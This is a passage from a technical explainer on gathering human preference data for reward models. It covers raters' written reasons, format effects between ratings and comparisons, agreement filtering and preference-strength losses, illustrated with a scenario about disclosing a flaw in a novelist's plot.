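To check the coding, two people who know the material fact should code the same sample separately, without seeing the votes. The developer then calculates kappa for each code. Kappa tends to be low for rare codes. If a language model codes the rest, the developer should first compare its codes with the human coders' on that sample. Results can vary greatly with the coding method. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues searched their explanations for keywords, they found helpfulness in 11.0 per cent and correctness in 12.9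 per cent. When a language model coded the same explanations, the figures were 77.5 and 61.4 per cent.

Some reasons will contradict the vote. If a rater chooses D but writes that B would help the novelist more, she may have clicked the wrong button, or she may think that comforting matters more tonight than helping. Software can point out the conflict and let her change either answer, and PrivacyAlign's interface included such warnings. PrivacyAlign also used a language model to score how specific each explanation was. When the model flagged many of one rater's explanations, the researchers reviewed them by hand and, if they confirmed that the quality was poor, removed all of that rater's work. Removing careless raters is reasonable, but a developer should not exclude people for writing badly or for defending white lies.

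She also shouldn't let a language model repair a contradictory explanation. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues considered using one to repair the 7.6 per cent of explanations that lacked a verdict, but left them out because the model might have invented something. They also made a smaller set with one explanation for each pair of responses, always from a rater who agreed with the overall verdict. For disclosure, that rule carries the same risk as HelpSteer3's filter on dissenting comments.

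### Finding what a rating scale lacks

None of the three draft scales, for disclosure, impression and care, covers Tom's reason. If many raters give it, the developer could add a score for how much the novelist can still do with what she learns from the response. Reasons can also show that a scale is not worth keeping. The HelpSteer2-Preference raters scored every response for complexity, but only 8.0 per cent of their explanations discussed it.

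Community Alignment, the five-country dataset, would be a good place to look for such gaps. Raters explained 44 per cent of its comparisons, or roughly 100,000. One rater preferred a response because it gave measured advice and recognised that children develop at their own pace. Zhang and colleagues collected explanations of individual comparisons, so a developer can connect each reason to a particular choice, whereas PRISM asked for general comments at the end of a conversation. They also had people audit the explanations for quality.

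A newer method drafts the dimensions automatically and lets people correct them. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense those reasons into ten or fifteen named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. They tested the method with 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. With 20 choices from each person, a preference model limited to the ten named dimensions predicted other choices better than one limited to ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

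Some participants also saw three inferences about their preferences after each choice. For dilemmas, letting people keep or remove each inference improved predictions by a further 4.5 points, and letting them adjust it on a five-level scale added 2.3. For films, adjusting the inferences added 2.6 points, but keeping or removing them made no significant difference. After choosing D, Ruth might see "You prefer an assistant that avoids bad news" and change it to apply only when the news can wait. The researchers also derived fifteen dimensions for chatbot responses, including conciseness and emotional resonance, but didn't test them with people. The dimensions captured only 6 per cent of the variation between responses.

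### Training a model to explain its verdict

A developer can also train a reward model to write a reason and then name the better response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and on its Chat-Hard category, which includes choosing between good and very good answers.

| What the model learned to produce | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
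|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, then the verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 |
| Only the sentence giving the verdict | 88.4 | 78.7 |
| Only "1" or "2" | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| A separate score for each response (best models) | 92.7 or more | 82.9 or more |

The researchers suggest that a model can work out why people prefer a response more effectively on its own than from their written explanations. They also suspect that comparing two responses is harder than scoring them one at a time, because the model must in effect score both and then compare the scores. This difficulty also affects the "1" or "2" model, so the explanations account for only 1.9 points of the gap between 88.1 and the scalar models' scores.

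On Chat-Hard, the category closest to the training data, explanations raised the score by 2.2 points. Their overall disadvantage came mostly from mathematics and code. Choosing between B and D is more like Chat-Hard, so the overall result may be too pessimistic for disclosure. Training on up to three people's explanations of each pair, instead of one person's, raised the model's Chat-Hard score from 71.7 to 82.2. The researchers warn that they had only about 6,600 general examples, written in free form, and that more data, another subject or more structured explanations could change the result.

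Later work suggests that reasons are more useful for checking a model's explanation than as text for the model to imitate. Wang, Liu and colleagues show that a model can choose the right answer without giving the right reasons. In their example, a user wanted adverts of under 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the answer that the human expert preferred. But o3's explanation pointed out that the other answer was too long and never named the product, while o3-mini's cited emoji and clear labels and matched none of the expert's four points.

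Their remedy is to have the model list its own reasons, match these one to one with the human points, and multiply two rewards:

Reward = (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if not) × (score for matching reasons)

Suppose a rater prefers B to D because B mentions the plot, advises waiting and suggests a first step. A model also picks B, so training on verdicts alone would give it full marks regardless of its reasons. Those reasons are (1) that B is longer and (2) that B suggests a first step. Only the second matches the rater's, and at that point half of the model's list is correct, so the score is 0.5 divided by the rater's three reasons, or 0.17. If the model had listed the matching reason first, it would have scored 0.33.

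This training beat training on verdicts alone by 3 points on one test of reward models and 7 points on another. *R-Align* (2026) uses a similar rule, rewarding a model only when its verdict is right and its reasoning is consistent with a reference explanation.

A reference explanation may miss something, and human ones are expensive. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades a model's explanation without a reference. It scores whether the explanation's claims are sound, whether it covers the important differences between the responses, and whether it supports the verdict, then takes the cube root of the product of the three scores. Scores of 1 for soundness, 0.2 for coverage and 0.9 for support give 0.56, compared with 0.70 for a simple average. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs match a better explanation with a worse one for the same correct verdict.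 The method raised accuracy by 2.7 to 3.7 points over training on verdicts alone, across two models and two tests.

The coverage score suits disclosure because another model lists the important differences before grading begins. An explanation that praises D's warmth without mentioning the plot would score poorly. But that model receives only the request, the two responses and the grading policy, so a developer would have to add the scenario record.

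Tamber and colleagues showed a language model, without training it, the human labels and explanations for two earlier drafts when it judged new ones. This raised the average kappa between pairs of AI judges from 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions. They also used such a judge to train small agents, and compared it with a reward model trained only on preferences and leak labels. In one agent, training with the reward model reduced leaks but raised omissions from 53.4 to 62.4 per cent, while training with the judge reduced leaks almost as much and left omissions at 51.2 per cent. The judge had the omission labels as well as the explanations, so the improvement may not come from the explanations.

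### Adding reasons to the preference loss

Explanations looked more promising in another study from about the same time. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had language models explain existing preferences and added the explanations to direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant without a separate reward model:

Loss = preference loss − γ × ln P(reason | message, both responses, which one won)

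The added term rewards the assistant for assigning a high probability to the stated reason, given which response won, and γ sets the term's weight. On one dataset, the assistant trained with this term beat its starting version about 60 per cent of the time after 3,000 pairs, while ordinary training needed 9,000 pairs to reach that rate. With the added term and more data, the win rate passed 66 per cent. The assistant's answers were also less than a fifth as long as those from ordinary training. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and the main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model.

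The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

| | HelpSteer2-Preference | Just and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the reasons | People | Language models |
| What they trained | A reward model | The assistant |
| Order | Reason, then verdict | Verdict given, then reason |
| Test | Choosing the better response | Writing better responses |

The order of the reason and the verdict may matter most, because a reason written first can lead a reward model to the wrong verdict. Just and colleagues give the verdict its own term in the loss, and the reason only adds to it.

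Bad reasons can still do harm. When Just and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each described a different pair, the assistant trained on them won less than 1 per cent of its contests against one trained on the correct explanations. An assistant trained on reversed explanations won 10 per cent. General reasons, such as clarity or conciseness, also worked faster than detailed ones, perhaps because they apply to more examples. That could be a drawback for disclosure, where an assistant would learn "D is kinder" more easily than "D is kinder, and she already knows about the plot".

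A machine-written reason also can't reveal a mistaken vote. If a language model were given Maya's vote for D, it would probably write a sensible case for encouraging the novelist, even though that was never Maya's reason. Human explanations avoid this problem, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that theirs could be used directly in a loss like this one.

### Whether people know their own reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report why they chose something. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then sometimes secretly handed them the photo they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. In 2012, Hall and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a survey of moral opinions, using a trick page that reversed some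 of the statements after people had marked their answers. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of two reversals, and participants often argued fluently for the opposite of what they had first marked.

Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people mostly make moral judgements by intuition and find arguments for them afterwards. His examples include people who condemn a taboo act in a story that rules out harm, and who still condemn it after running out of reasons. Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2015 that many such people don't believe the act was harmless, so their reasons may be genuine. Tom could be in a similar position if he reads that the novelist can delay but doubts that she would.

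The preference data may show the same problem. Only 5.9 per cent of the HelpSteer2-Preference explanations mentioned style, such as friendliness, and only 1.4 per cent mentioned agreement with the user or matching the user's writing style, although earlier research had found that such features influence choices substantially. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues attribute these low figures to their instructions, which told raters to put substance first. But raters given such instructions may still be swayed by style and leave it out of their explanations. The film experiment gives another reason for caution, because participants who could keep or remove inferences preferred the resulting summary of their tastes even though it predicted their choices no better.

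A developer can test a stated reason by changing the thing it refers to. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which looks for the causes of a reward model's preferences, asks for explanations that each name one behaviour a small edit could add or remove. The same rule works for reasons given by people. If raters say they chose D because the novelist is fragile, new raters can judge the same pair with a novelist who takes criticism well. If D's share falls from 56 to 35 per cent, fragility matters. If it stays near 56, the raters who mentioned fragility were probably responding to something else, such as D's warmth. The test applies to the group, so it can't show what influenced Ruth.

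A written reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the rater's choice. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite research suggesting that raters judge more carefully when they must explain their choices. A reason also gives the developer a claim to check. Tom's claim that it is too late is false in this scenario whether or not it influenced his vote, and he may well change his vote once he learns that. Maya's explanation shows that she missed the omission, even if she really chose D for its friendly tone.

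Ruth's reason is harder to use because it concerns how she weighs one value against another, which can't be checked against the scenario record. She might have liked D's tone and thought of the novelist's fragility afterwards. A developer can correct votes, or ask for them again, based on what raters wrote about the novelist's situation. But a reason like Ruth's should get extra weight only if changing the novelist's fragility also changes the votes.

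## Why the same people answer differently in different formats

Raters may also judge the novelist's situation differently when only the format changes. A rater who scores B and D on different days might give D the higher score, then choose B when she sees them together. A reward model trained on her ratings would learn to favour D, while one trained on her choices would favour B.

### Ratings and comparisons that disagree

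Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had crowdworkers judge 500 pairs of answers to general requests. One group of 13 rated each answer on its own from 1 to 7. A different group of 13 saw both answers and either picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. They report that the two formats gave different results for 58 per cent of pairs, although their detailed results for the crowdworkers add up to 59.4 per cent.

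| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same in both formats | 40.6% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Three-quarters of the inconsistency comes from ties. Ratings produced more ties than comparisons (40.8 against 30.9 per cent), partly because the comparison form asked people to use "equal" sparingly. Rounding may have added more ties. To measure agreement, the researchers averaged three people's ratings and rounded to a whole number, so averages of 5.67 and 6.33 both became 6.

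The two groups also contained different people, and people disagreed even within one format. When a fourth person made the same comparisons as three others, the fourth agreed with the majority 62.7 per cent of the time, counting half a point whenever only one of the two verdicts was a tie. Scoring the table above the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0 / 2, or 63.1 per cent, so the two formats agreed about as often as one rater agreed with three others. Agreement between formats was easier to reach in one way, because both verdicts came from groups, and a group's verdict should be steadier than one person's. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from the format, but we can't tell how much from this study.

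GPT-3.5 provides a cleaner test in one respect, because the same model judged in both formats. Its judgements were inconsistent on 58 per cent of 42,000 pairs. On 49 per cent, only one format produced a tie, and on 9 per cent the two formats produced opposite winners. But the researchers counted a tie whenever the model changed its choice after they swapped the order of the answers, which raised the number of ties.

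They also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new requests, and each reward model picked the best answer to each request. People then compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

| How people judged the answers | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
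|---|---|---|
| By comparison | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Training on comparisons looked clearly better than training on ratings when people compared the answers, but no better when they rated them. With 553 requests, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the second row shows no real difference and the first is only fairly strong evidence of one. The pattern recurred when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss, which suggests that it came from the data rather than the loss.

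These models were small and are long out of date, so the sizes of the gaps are mainly of historical interest. The pattern is still a reason to test a reward model in a format it wasn't trained on. A developer who trains on comparisons and tests only with comparisons may overestimate the improvement.

### Ratings and comparisons that agree

Ratings and comparisons matched much better in HelpSteer2-Preference, the dataset for which Wang and colleagues also collected written explanations. Each person saw two answers to a request, rated both for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much, from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. Strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings.

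Even so, when two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, raters showed a consistent preference for one in 45.5 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons detect differences that a five-point scale misses. Some of those preferences may instead come from the instructions, which told raters to choose the shorter answer if they saw no other difference. In the novel scenario, a rater who missed the omission could choose D over the longer B because of that rule.

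By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 20 per cent of pairs were tied in only one format, compared with 45 per cent in the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues. About 27 per cent of pairs had equal helpfulness ratings, and in 45.5 per cent of those, or 12 per cent of all pairs, there was still an overall preference. Another 7.4 per cent of all pairs had different ratings but no overall preference.

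The two studies' results differ partly because they measured consistency differently. If people rate two answers equally and then slightly prefer one, Bansal and colleagues count the pair as inconsistent, but such a pair hardly lowers a correlation. The HelpSteer2-Preference raters also gave both ratings and preferences in one session. Someone who has just given B a 4 and D a 3 will probably choose B, if only to avoid contradicting herself.

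Averaging matters too. Wang and colleagues took the three most similar preferences for each pair, averaged them, and dropped the 10 per cent of pairs where even those three were far apart. This raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.84. (Bansal and colleagues also combined three people's comparisons, but by majority vote, which discards the strength of each preference.)

An invented example shows how much averaging and shared raters could raise the correlation between two formats without changing what they measure. Suppose the real differences between pairs of answers have a variance of 1. Each person's judgement adds her own taste and random slips, each with a variance of 0.5. Her taste stays the same in both formats, but her slips differ.

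| Who answers | Correlation between formats |
|---|---|
| One person in each format | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 |
| Three people in each format, all different | 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75 |
| The same three people in both formats | (1 + 0.5/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.88 |

Individuals can therefore disagree a good deal even when the correlation is 0.90. The correlation is also weak evidence about how people rate an answer shown alone, because everyone in HelpSteer2-Preference saw both answers before rating either. Like the filters discussed earlier, Wang and colleagues' rule for dropping pairs could discard real disagreement, for example if four raters comparing B with D answered −3, −1, 2 and 3.

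### Judging one answer or two

Psychologists documented such reversals long before anyone trained a reward model. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, review studies in which people judged options either together or one at a time. In one study, students said what salary they would pay a programmer who knew the computer language KY.

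| Candidate | KY programs written | Grades (out of 5) | Salary when judged together | Salary when judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Second | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade, but not whether ten programs was a lot. So the number of programs had little effect when they saw one candidate, and much more when they could compare 70 with 10. Hsee and colleagues call this the evaluability hypothesis. An attribute that is hard to judge alone has more influence when people see the options side by side.

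Researchers tested this explanation by making the difficult attribute easier to judge. They asked 202 students to price one or both of two CD players, one with less sound distortion and one that held more discs. Most students did not know whether 0.01 per cent distortion was good. Those who saw both players offered more for the clearer one ($228 against $204), but among those who saw only one, offers were higher for the one that held more discs ($256 against $212). When the researchers added that distortion usually runs from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent, students offered more for the clearer player in both formats.

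Raters who don't know about the missing plot can easily judge D's warmth but not its completeness. If B is next to it, they can see what D left out. Suppose they would give D a 6 if they missed the omission and a 3 if they noticed it, and would give B a 5 either way. D then beats B on average only if fewer than a third of them notice. If 20 per cent notice when they see D alone, D averages 5.4 and wins. If 90 per cent notice when B is alongside, D averages 3.3 and loses.

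The prediction changes for raters who know about the plot. Hsee and colleagues point out that people can usually judge a yes-or-no attribute, such as whether a vase is broken, without a comparison. Informed raters can judge whether D mentions the plot in the same way. Warmth may be harder to judge without a second answer for comparison, so it could gain weight when these raters see two answers together. If so, D would do slightly better beside B than alone.

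An example from Bansal and colleagues shows how much a standard helps people who judge a single answer. A request asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, and both answers broke its rules. People who compared the two preferred the longer one, and one person called the shorter one "kind of boring". But people who saw only the longer answer gave it a 2 and listed the rules it broke, while the shorter one got a 4. They knew what to check because the request stated the rules. The novelist's question doesn't mention the plot, so a rater needs the scenario record to check D in the same way.

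Hsee and colleagues describe another explanation for some of these reversals. Max Bazerman and others proposed that people follow what they want when they judge one option, and what they think they should want when they compare two. When people saw both settlements of a dispute between neighbours, 75 per cent preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When they saw one at a time, 71 per cent rated the equal split as more acceptable. Bazerman and colleagues treat the larger payment as what people feel they should consider and fairness as what they want. On this account, a rater who wants to comfort the novelist but thinks she should be honest would favour B more when comparing it with D, even if she had already noticed D's omission when judging D alone.

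Rating responses one after another doesn't fully separate them, because a rater may remember response B when she rates response D. A developer who wants to know how D comes across by itself should show each rater only one response to each scenario.

### Choosing, rating and matching

People's answers can also depend on what they are asked to do with the options, even when they see them together. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012, a reprint of work from 1988) contrasts choosing an option with matching, in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally good. If people had fixed preferences, both methods would put the options in the same order.

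Hsee and colleagues recount an example with two candidates for an engineering job. The first scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and the second scored 78 and 91. Most people chose the first. When the researchers removed one of the scores and asked what score would make the candidates equal, the answers usually implied a preference for the second.

Suppose someone says the first candidate would need a human relations score of 80 to match the second. She is treating 8 technical points as worth 11 human relations points, or about 1.4 each. But if she chooses the first candidate with his actual score of 76, she is treating those 8 points as worth at least 15, or about 1.9 each. This is the prominence effect, in which people give the more important attribute, here technical skill, more weight when choosing than when matching.

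Reward data rarely involve matching, but Fischer and Hawkins (1993) extended the finding to ratings in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*. People favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute most often when they chose or said how strongly they preferred one option, less often when they gave ratings, and least often when they matched. In *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999), Fischer, Carmon and colleagues suggest this is because people rely more on the main attribute when their goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal.

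Between B and D, raters who put honesty first should favour B more strongly when choosing than when rating, and those who put kindness first should favour D more strongly. If raters split into these two groups, their choices could make them look further apart than their ratings do.

The effect may not appear when raters apply a developer's guidelines instead of their own values. In *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task* (Huber, Ariely and Fischer, 2002), 80 business students judged ski trips for an imaginary company. Bars on the screen showed how much the company valued each of five attributes, such as price and snow, and the students earned more if they followed those values closely. They gave the most important attribute slightly too little weight in both choices (7 per cent) and ratings (9 per cent), but neither error was statistically significant. Having five attributes and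 visible weights may have discouraged them from concentrating on one attribute.

They made a different mistake, giving too much weight to bad features. They overweighted the difference between the worst and middle levels of an attribute by 39 per cent when choosing and 18 per cent when rating. In a second study, with 60 students and more complicated values, the figures were 30 and 21 per cent, which were not significantly different. If raters with guidelines behave in the same way, they could penalise D's silence about the plot and A's harshness more when choosing than when rating. B would benefit because it has no very bad feature.

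The table shows the predictions for B and D. The first column of predictions compares seeing two responses together with seeing each alone, and the second compares choosing with rating when raters see both responses.

| Rater | Seeing both instead of one | Choosing instead of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the plot, puts honesty first | B gains | B gains |
| Doesn't know about the plot, puts kindness first | B gains | D gains |
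| Knows about the plot, puts honesty first | D may gain slightly | B gains |
| Knows about the plot, puts kindness first | D may gain slightly | D gains |

These are only predictions, based on experiments about programmers, CD players and job candidates. No published study appears to have tested them on disclosure.

### Which view should count

The novelist will read one answer, which is a good argument for having raters judge each response alone. When raters see C and D side by side, the clause about the plot stands out because it is the main difference between them. They may then give C full credit for a warning that the novelist could miss, so comparisons can make C look more informative than it would be to her.

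The counterargument is that D may do well alone only because raters, like Maya, don't know what is missing. Seeing B gives them some of the information that the novelist would want her adviser to take into account.

I think the second argument is stronger for judging which response is better for her, and the first is stronger for judging what she will believe after reading a response. A developer can ask people who know about the plot which response is better for her, and can show raters one response at a time to ask what she will believe. Telling raters the fact is more dependable than relying on a comparison to inform them, because a comparison works only if the other response contains the fact.

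### Testing for a format effect

A team can measure how much the format matters by assigning raters to formats at random and giving every group the same items. The four 14-word responses drafted earlier suit this well, since they vary warmth and disclosure separately. Three groups are enough to separate the two findings:

- The first group rates one response per scenario.
- The second group sees two responses and rates both.
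- The third group sees the same two responses and chooses one.

One group of raters can rate responses one at a time, a second can rate them in pairs, and a third can choose between the two in each pair. A difference between the first and second groups then comes from seeing one response or two, and a difference between the second and third comes from rating or choosing. Comparing only the first and third groups would mix these effects. Every group should get the same question, scenario record and training, and no rater should switch format partway through.

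The developer then estimates *f*, the value of stating the fault, and *w*, the value of warmth, separately in each group. For ratings, *f* is the average score of responses that state the fault minus the average for those that omit it, and *w* is the average for warm responses minus the average for brisk ones. For choices, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both. If raters choose the response that states the fault in 70 per cent of equally warm pairs, *f* is 0.85, and if they choose the warmer response in 65 per cent of pairs with the same content, *w* is 0.62.

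Points on a scale and Bradley–Terry rewards have different units, so the developer should compare the share of the total that comes from honesty:

Weight on honesty = f / (f + w)

Here are some invented results.

| Format | f | w | Weight on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one response | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Rating two together | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| Choosing between two | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

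In this example, seeing a second response raises the weight on honesty by 0.25, and choosing between the two raises it by another 0.13. The 0.13 could easily be due to chance, because even with 400 independent votes on each kind of pair, the estimate of 0.58 alone has a margin of error of about 0.10. If *f* or *w* is negative, the share is meaningless, and the developer should report the two values separately.

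She also needs to know how much the weight would vary if the format stayed the same, which the comparison by Bansal and colleagues leaves unclear. She can estimate this by splitting each group randomly in half and comparing the two halves' weights, as in split-half reliability. If the halves of one group often differ by 0.25, a difference of 0.25 between groups is weak evidence of a format effect.

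Finally, half the raters in each group should receive the note about the missing plot. If people who see D alone favour it because they can't tell what is missing, the note should shrink or even reverse the gap between the first two groups. If the gap stays as wide, Bazerman's explanation becomes more plausible, because the raters knew about the omission and still minded it less when they saw D alone.

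## Choosing a mix of formats for a fixed budget

If the format can change the answers, a developer can't choose one on price alone. The table lists what each format costs and what it provides. The times and agreement figures come mostly from studies described earlier.

| Format | Time | Agreement | What a reward model can learn | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 419 seconds for two long answers | Kappa 0.49 | Which is better and, over many votes, by how much | Whether either is acceptable |
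| Ranking | 336 seconds for four image descriptions | 0.47 between one person's two attempts | The order of a whole set | The same, and reliable order in the middle |
| Best-worst choice | Nearly twice as long as ranking, over eleven rounds | 0.69 between one person's two attempts | The extremes of each set | The order of the middle two |
| Rating | 7 hours for 150 paintings, against 108 for comparisons | 0.24 reliability for a single rating | The level of each quality | Small differences, and some of the signal to strictness |
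| Rewrite | 681 seconds for an image description | No standard measure | An answer that nobody had offered | How much better it is |
| Written reason | 36 seconds more per pair for marks and ticked reasons | Depends on the coding | Mistakes and missing criteria | Influences that raters don't report |

Only the agreement figures for ranking and best-worst choice are on the same scale, because one study measured both. The times are for material much longer than six short answers to a novelist, so they are a poor guide to her budget. They suggest that reading accounts for much of the time spent when the material is long, which matters for the plan below.

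### The most that one answer can convey

A judgement with *N* possible answers can convey at most log₂ *N* bits of information. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| Judgement | Possible answers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2 | 1 bit |
| Best-worst choice from four | 4 × 3 = 12 | 3.6 bits |
| Ranking of six | 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 720 | 9.5 bits |
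| Six five-point ratings | 5⁶ = 15,625 | 13.9 bits |

Fifteen votes, one for each pair of six responses, can hold at most 15 bits of information. But a rater who never contradicts herself can produce only 720 of the 32,768 possible voting patterns, so her votes contain the same 9.5 bits as her ranking of the six responses.

Real judgements carry far less, because part of each answer reflects slips and personal taste. Suppose the developer has no idea whether B or D is better, and a rater picks the better one 70 per cent of the time. Her vote then carries:

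1 + 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.12 bits

Even in the best case, it takes more than eight such votes to provide one bit of information. At 90 per cent accuracy, a vote carries 0.53 bits.

Ratings fall further below their ceiling. In Broukhim and colleagues' study of everyday requests, a single text rating had a reliability of 0.24. If quality and error are both normally distributed, a rating with reliability *R* carries ½ log₂(1 / (1 − *R*)) bits about the response, or about 0.2 bits here. Six ratings with independent errors would carry about 1.2 bits, compared with a ceiling of 13.9.

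A bit of information may also be irrelevant to what the developer wants to know, as when raters vote without having heard about the missing plot.

### A test on the same responses

Most comparisons of formats use different responses for each format. Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset avoids this problem because its raters scored two responses and then compared them. They scored each response on five qualities, then chose one of six degrees of preference or said that neither response was valid. Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues could therefore train reward models on ratings and on comparisons of the same responses to the same requests.

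The seventh option gives comparisons a little of the information that ratings provide. A rater who sees only D and F could use it to reject both instead of picking the less misleading one. The researchers left these rejections out of training, but a disclosure team should keep them because they show which scenarios need better responses.

Under the guidelines, raters were to put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. An incomplete answer counted as less correct than a complete one, so an informed rater who followed the guidelines would have to mark D down. Kindness carried no weight. The results therefore show how well the formats record judgements of general quality, and applying them to a conflict between candour and care takes some inference.

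### What the filters remove

The filter described earlier, which keeps the three most similar answers and drops pairs where even those are far apart, raised kappa for the preferences from 0.489 to 0.843. This version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers then dropped the 22 per cent of pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs and raised kappa to 0.878. Kappa for the helpfulness ratings was 0.791, also after removing outliers.

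Keeping only the most similar answers always raises agreement, so 0.878 and 0.791 are not evidence that people agree more when they compare. Suppose five raters each toss a coin to choose between B and D. At least three must choose the same option, so keeping the three most similar answers produces perfect agreement every time. The effect is weaker with more options and fewer raters.

The filter can also make a split vote look unanimous. If three raters call D better (−2) and two call B better (+2), the three similar answers are all −2. The pair passes every check, and the reward model learns that D is clearly better, with nothing in the training data to show that two of the five raters preferred B.

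In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) derived each rater's preference from the difference between her two helpfulness scores in the unfiltered ratings behind HelpSteer2. Agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.389, lower than the 0.489 for preferences that raters stated directly, though the two sets of pairs may not be identical. In 24 per cent of pairs, raters had more than slight preferences for opposite responses. In samples of such pairs from HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, the researchers found that taste or an ambiguous request contributed to more than three-quarters of the disagreements. Errors in a response contributed to 24 per cent of those in the HelpSteer2 sample.

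They also found that ordinary reward models hide this division. One model trained on combined ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, and still 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite responses. The researchers instead trained a model on every rater's judgement to predict a distribution of scores for each response, so a response that divides people gets a wide spread. This model was better at separating disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

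Filtering does help on standard tests. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs with widely spread answers, their reward model's score on RewardBench fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every rater's answer lowered it to 92.3. But every item on RewardBench has one correct choice, so the test cannot measure whether a model recognises that people are divided. In disclosure, the disagreement over D is often the finding. A developer should filter out careless answers, using checks that don't depend on whether a rater agrees with the others, and keep the raw answers.

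### Using the strength of a preference

When raters say how much better a response is, the developer can build that into the loss. Let *m* be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and let Δ be the reward model's gap in favour of the response that the rater chose. The Bradley–Terry loss ignores *m*. There are two common ways to include it:

Margin loss = −ln σ(Δ − m)

Scaled loss = −m × ln σ(Δ)

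The margin loss pushes the two scores further apart when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss gives a strong preference the weight of several votes.

| Model's prediction | Rater's answer | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, by 1 | Slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Right, by 1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| Wrong, by 3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

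In the second row, the margin loss penalises the model heavily even though it picked the right response. The scaled loss is largest for confident mistakes.

The choice of loss can decide which answer wins. Suppose 60 raters find D slightly better than B, while 40 find B much better than D. D ends up ahead by ln(60/40), or 0.41, under the plain loss and by 0.40 under the margin loss. Under the scaled loss, the 40 strong preferences count as 120 votes, and B wins by ln(120/60), or 0.69.

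That may be what the developer wants, since the people who object to D object strongly. But she chose the values 1, 2 and 3, and if "much better" counted for 1.5 instead of 3, B and D would tie.

Raters also differ in how readily they use the strong options. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 pairs with the same seven options from two suppliers of raters. One supplier's preferences clustered around "better" in each direction, and the other's around no difference. The researchers suspect that the suppliers trained people differently, although the second group's requests may also have been easier. Under the scaled loss, raters who use the strong options more often have more influence on the reward model. If those raters also favour candour, the model will score candid replies higher. Dividing each rater's strengths by her own average would reduce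 this problem, but would also hide real differences in how much people care.

### Ratings, comparisons and both

These are the RewardBench scores from HelpSteer2-Preference. All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training data | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

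A model trained with the regression loss on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0, and one trained on ratings of all five qualities scored 92.4. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 0.9 points, and the researchers chose which version of each model to report by its RewardBench score. The 0.3-point gap between the best comparison model and the best rating model is therefore too small to show that either is better.

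Using both ratings and comparisons gave the best result. A model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons with the scaled loss scored 93.7. Extrapolating the second stage's change in the model's weights to about one and a half times its size raised the score to 94.1.

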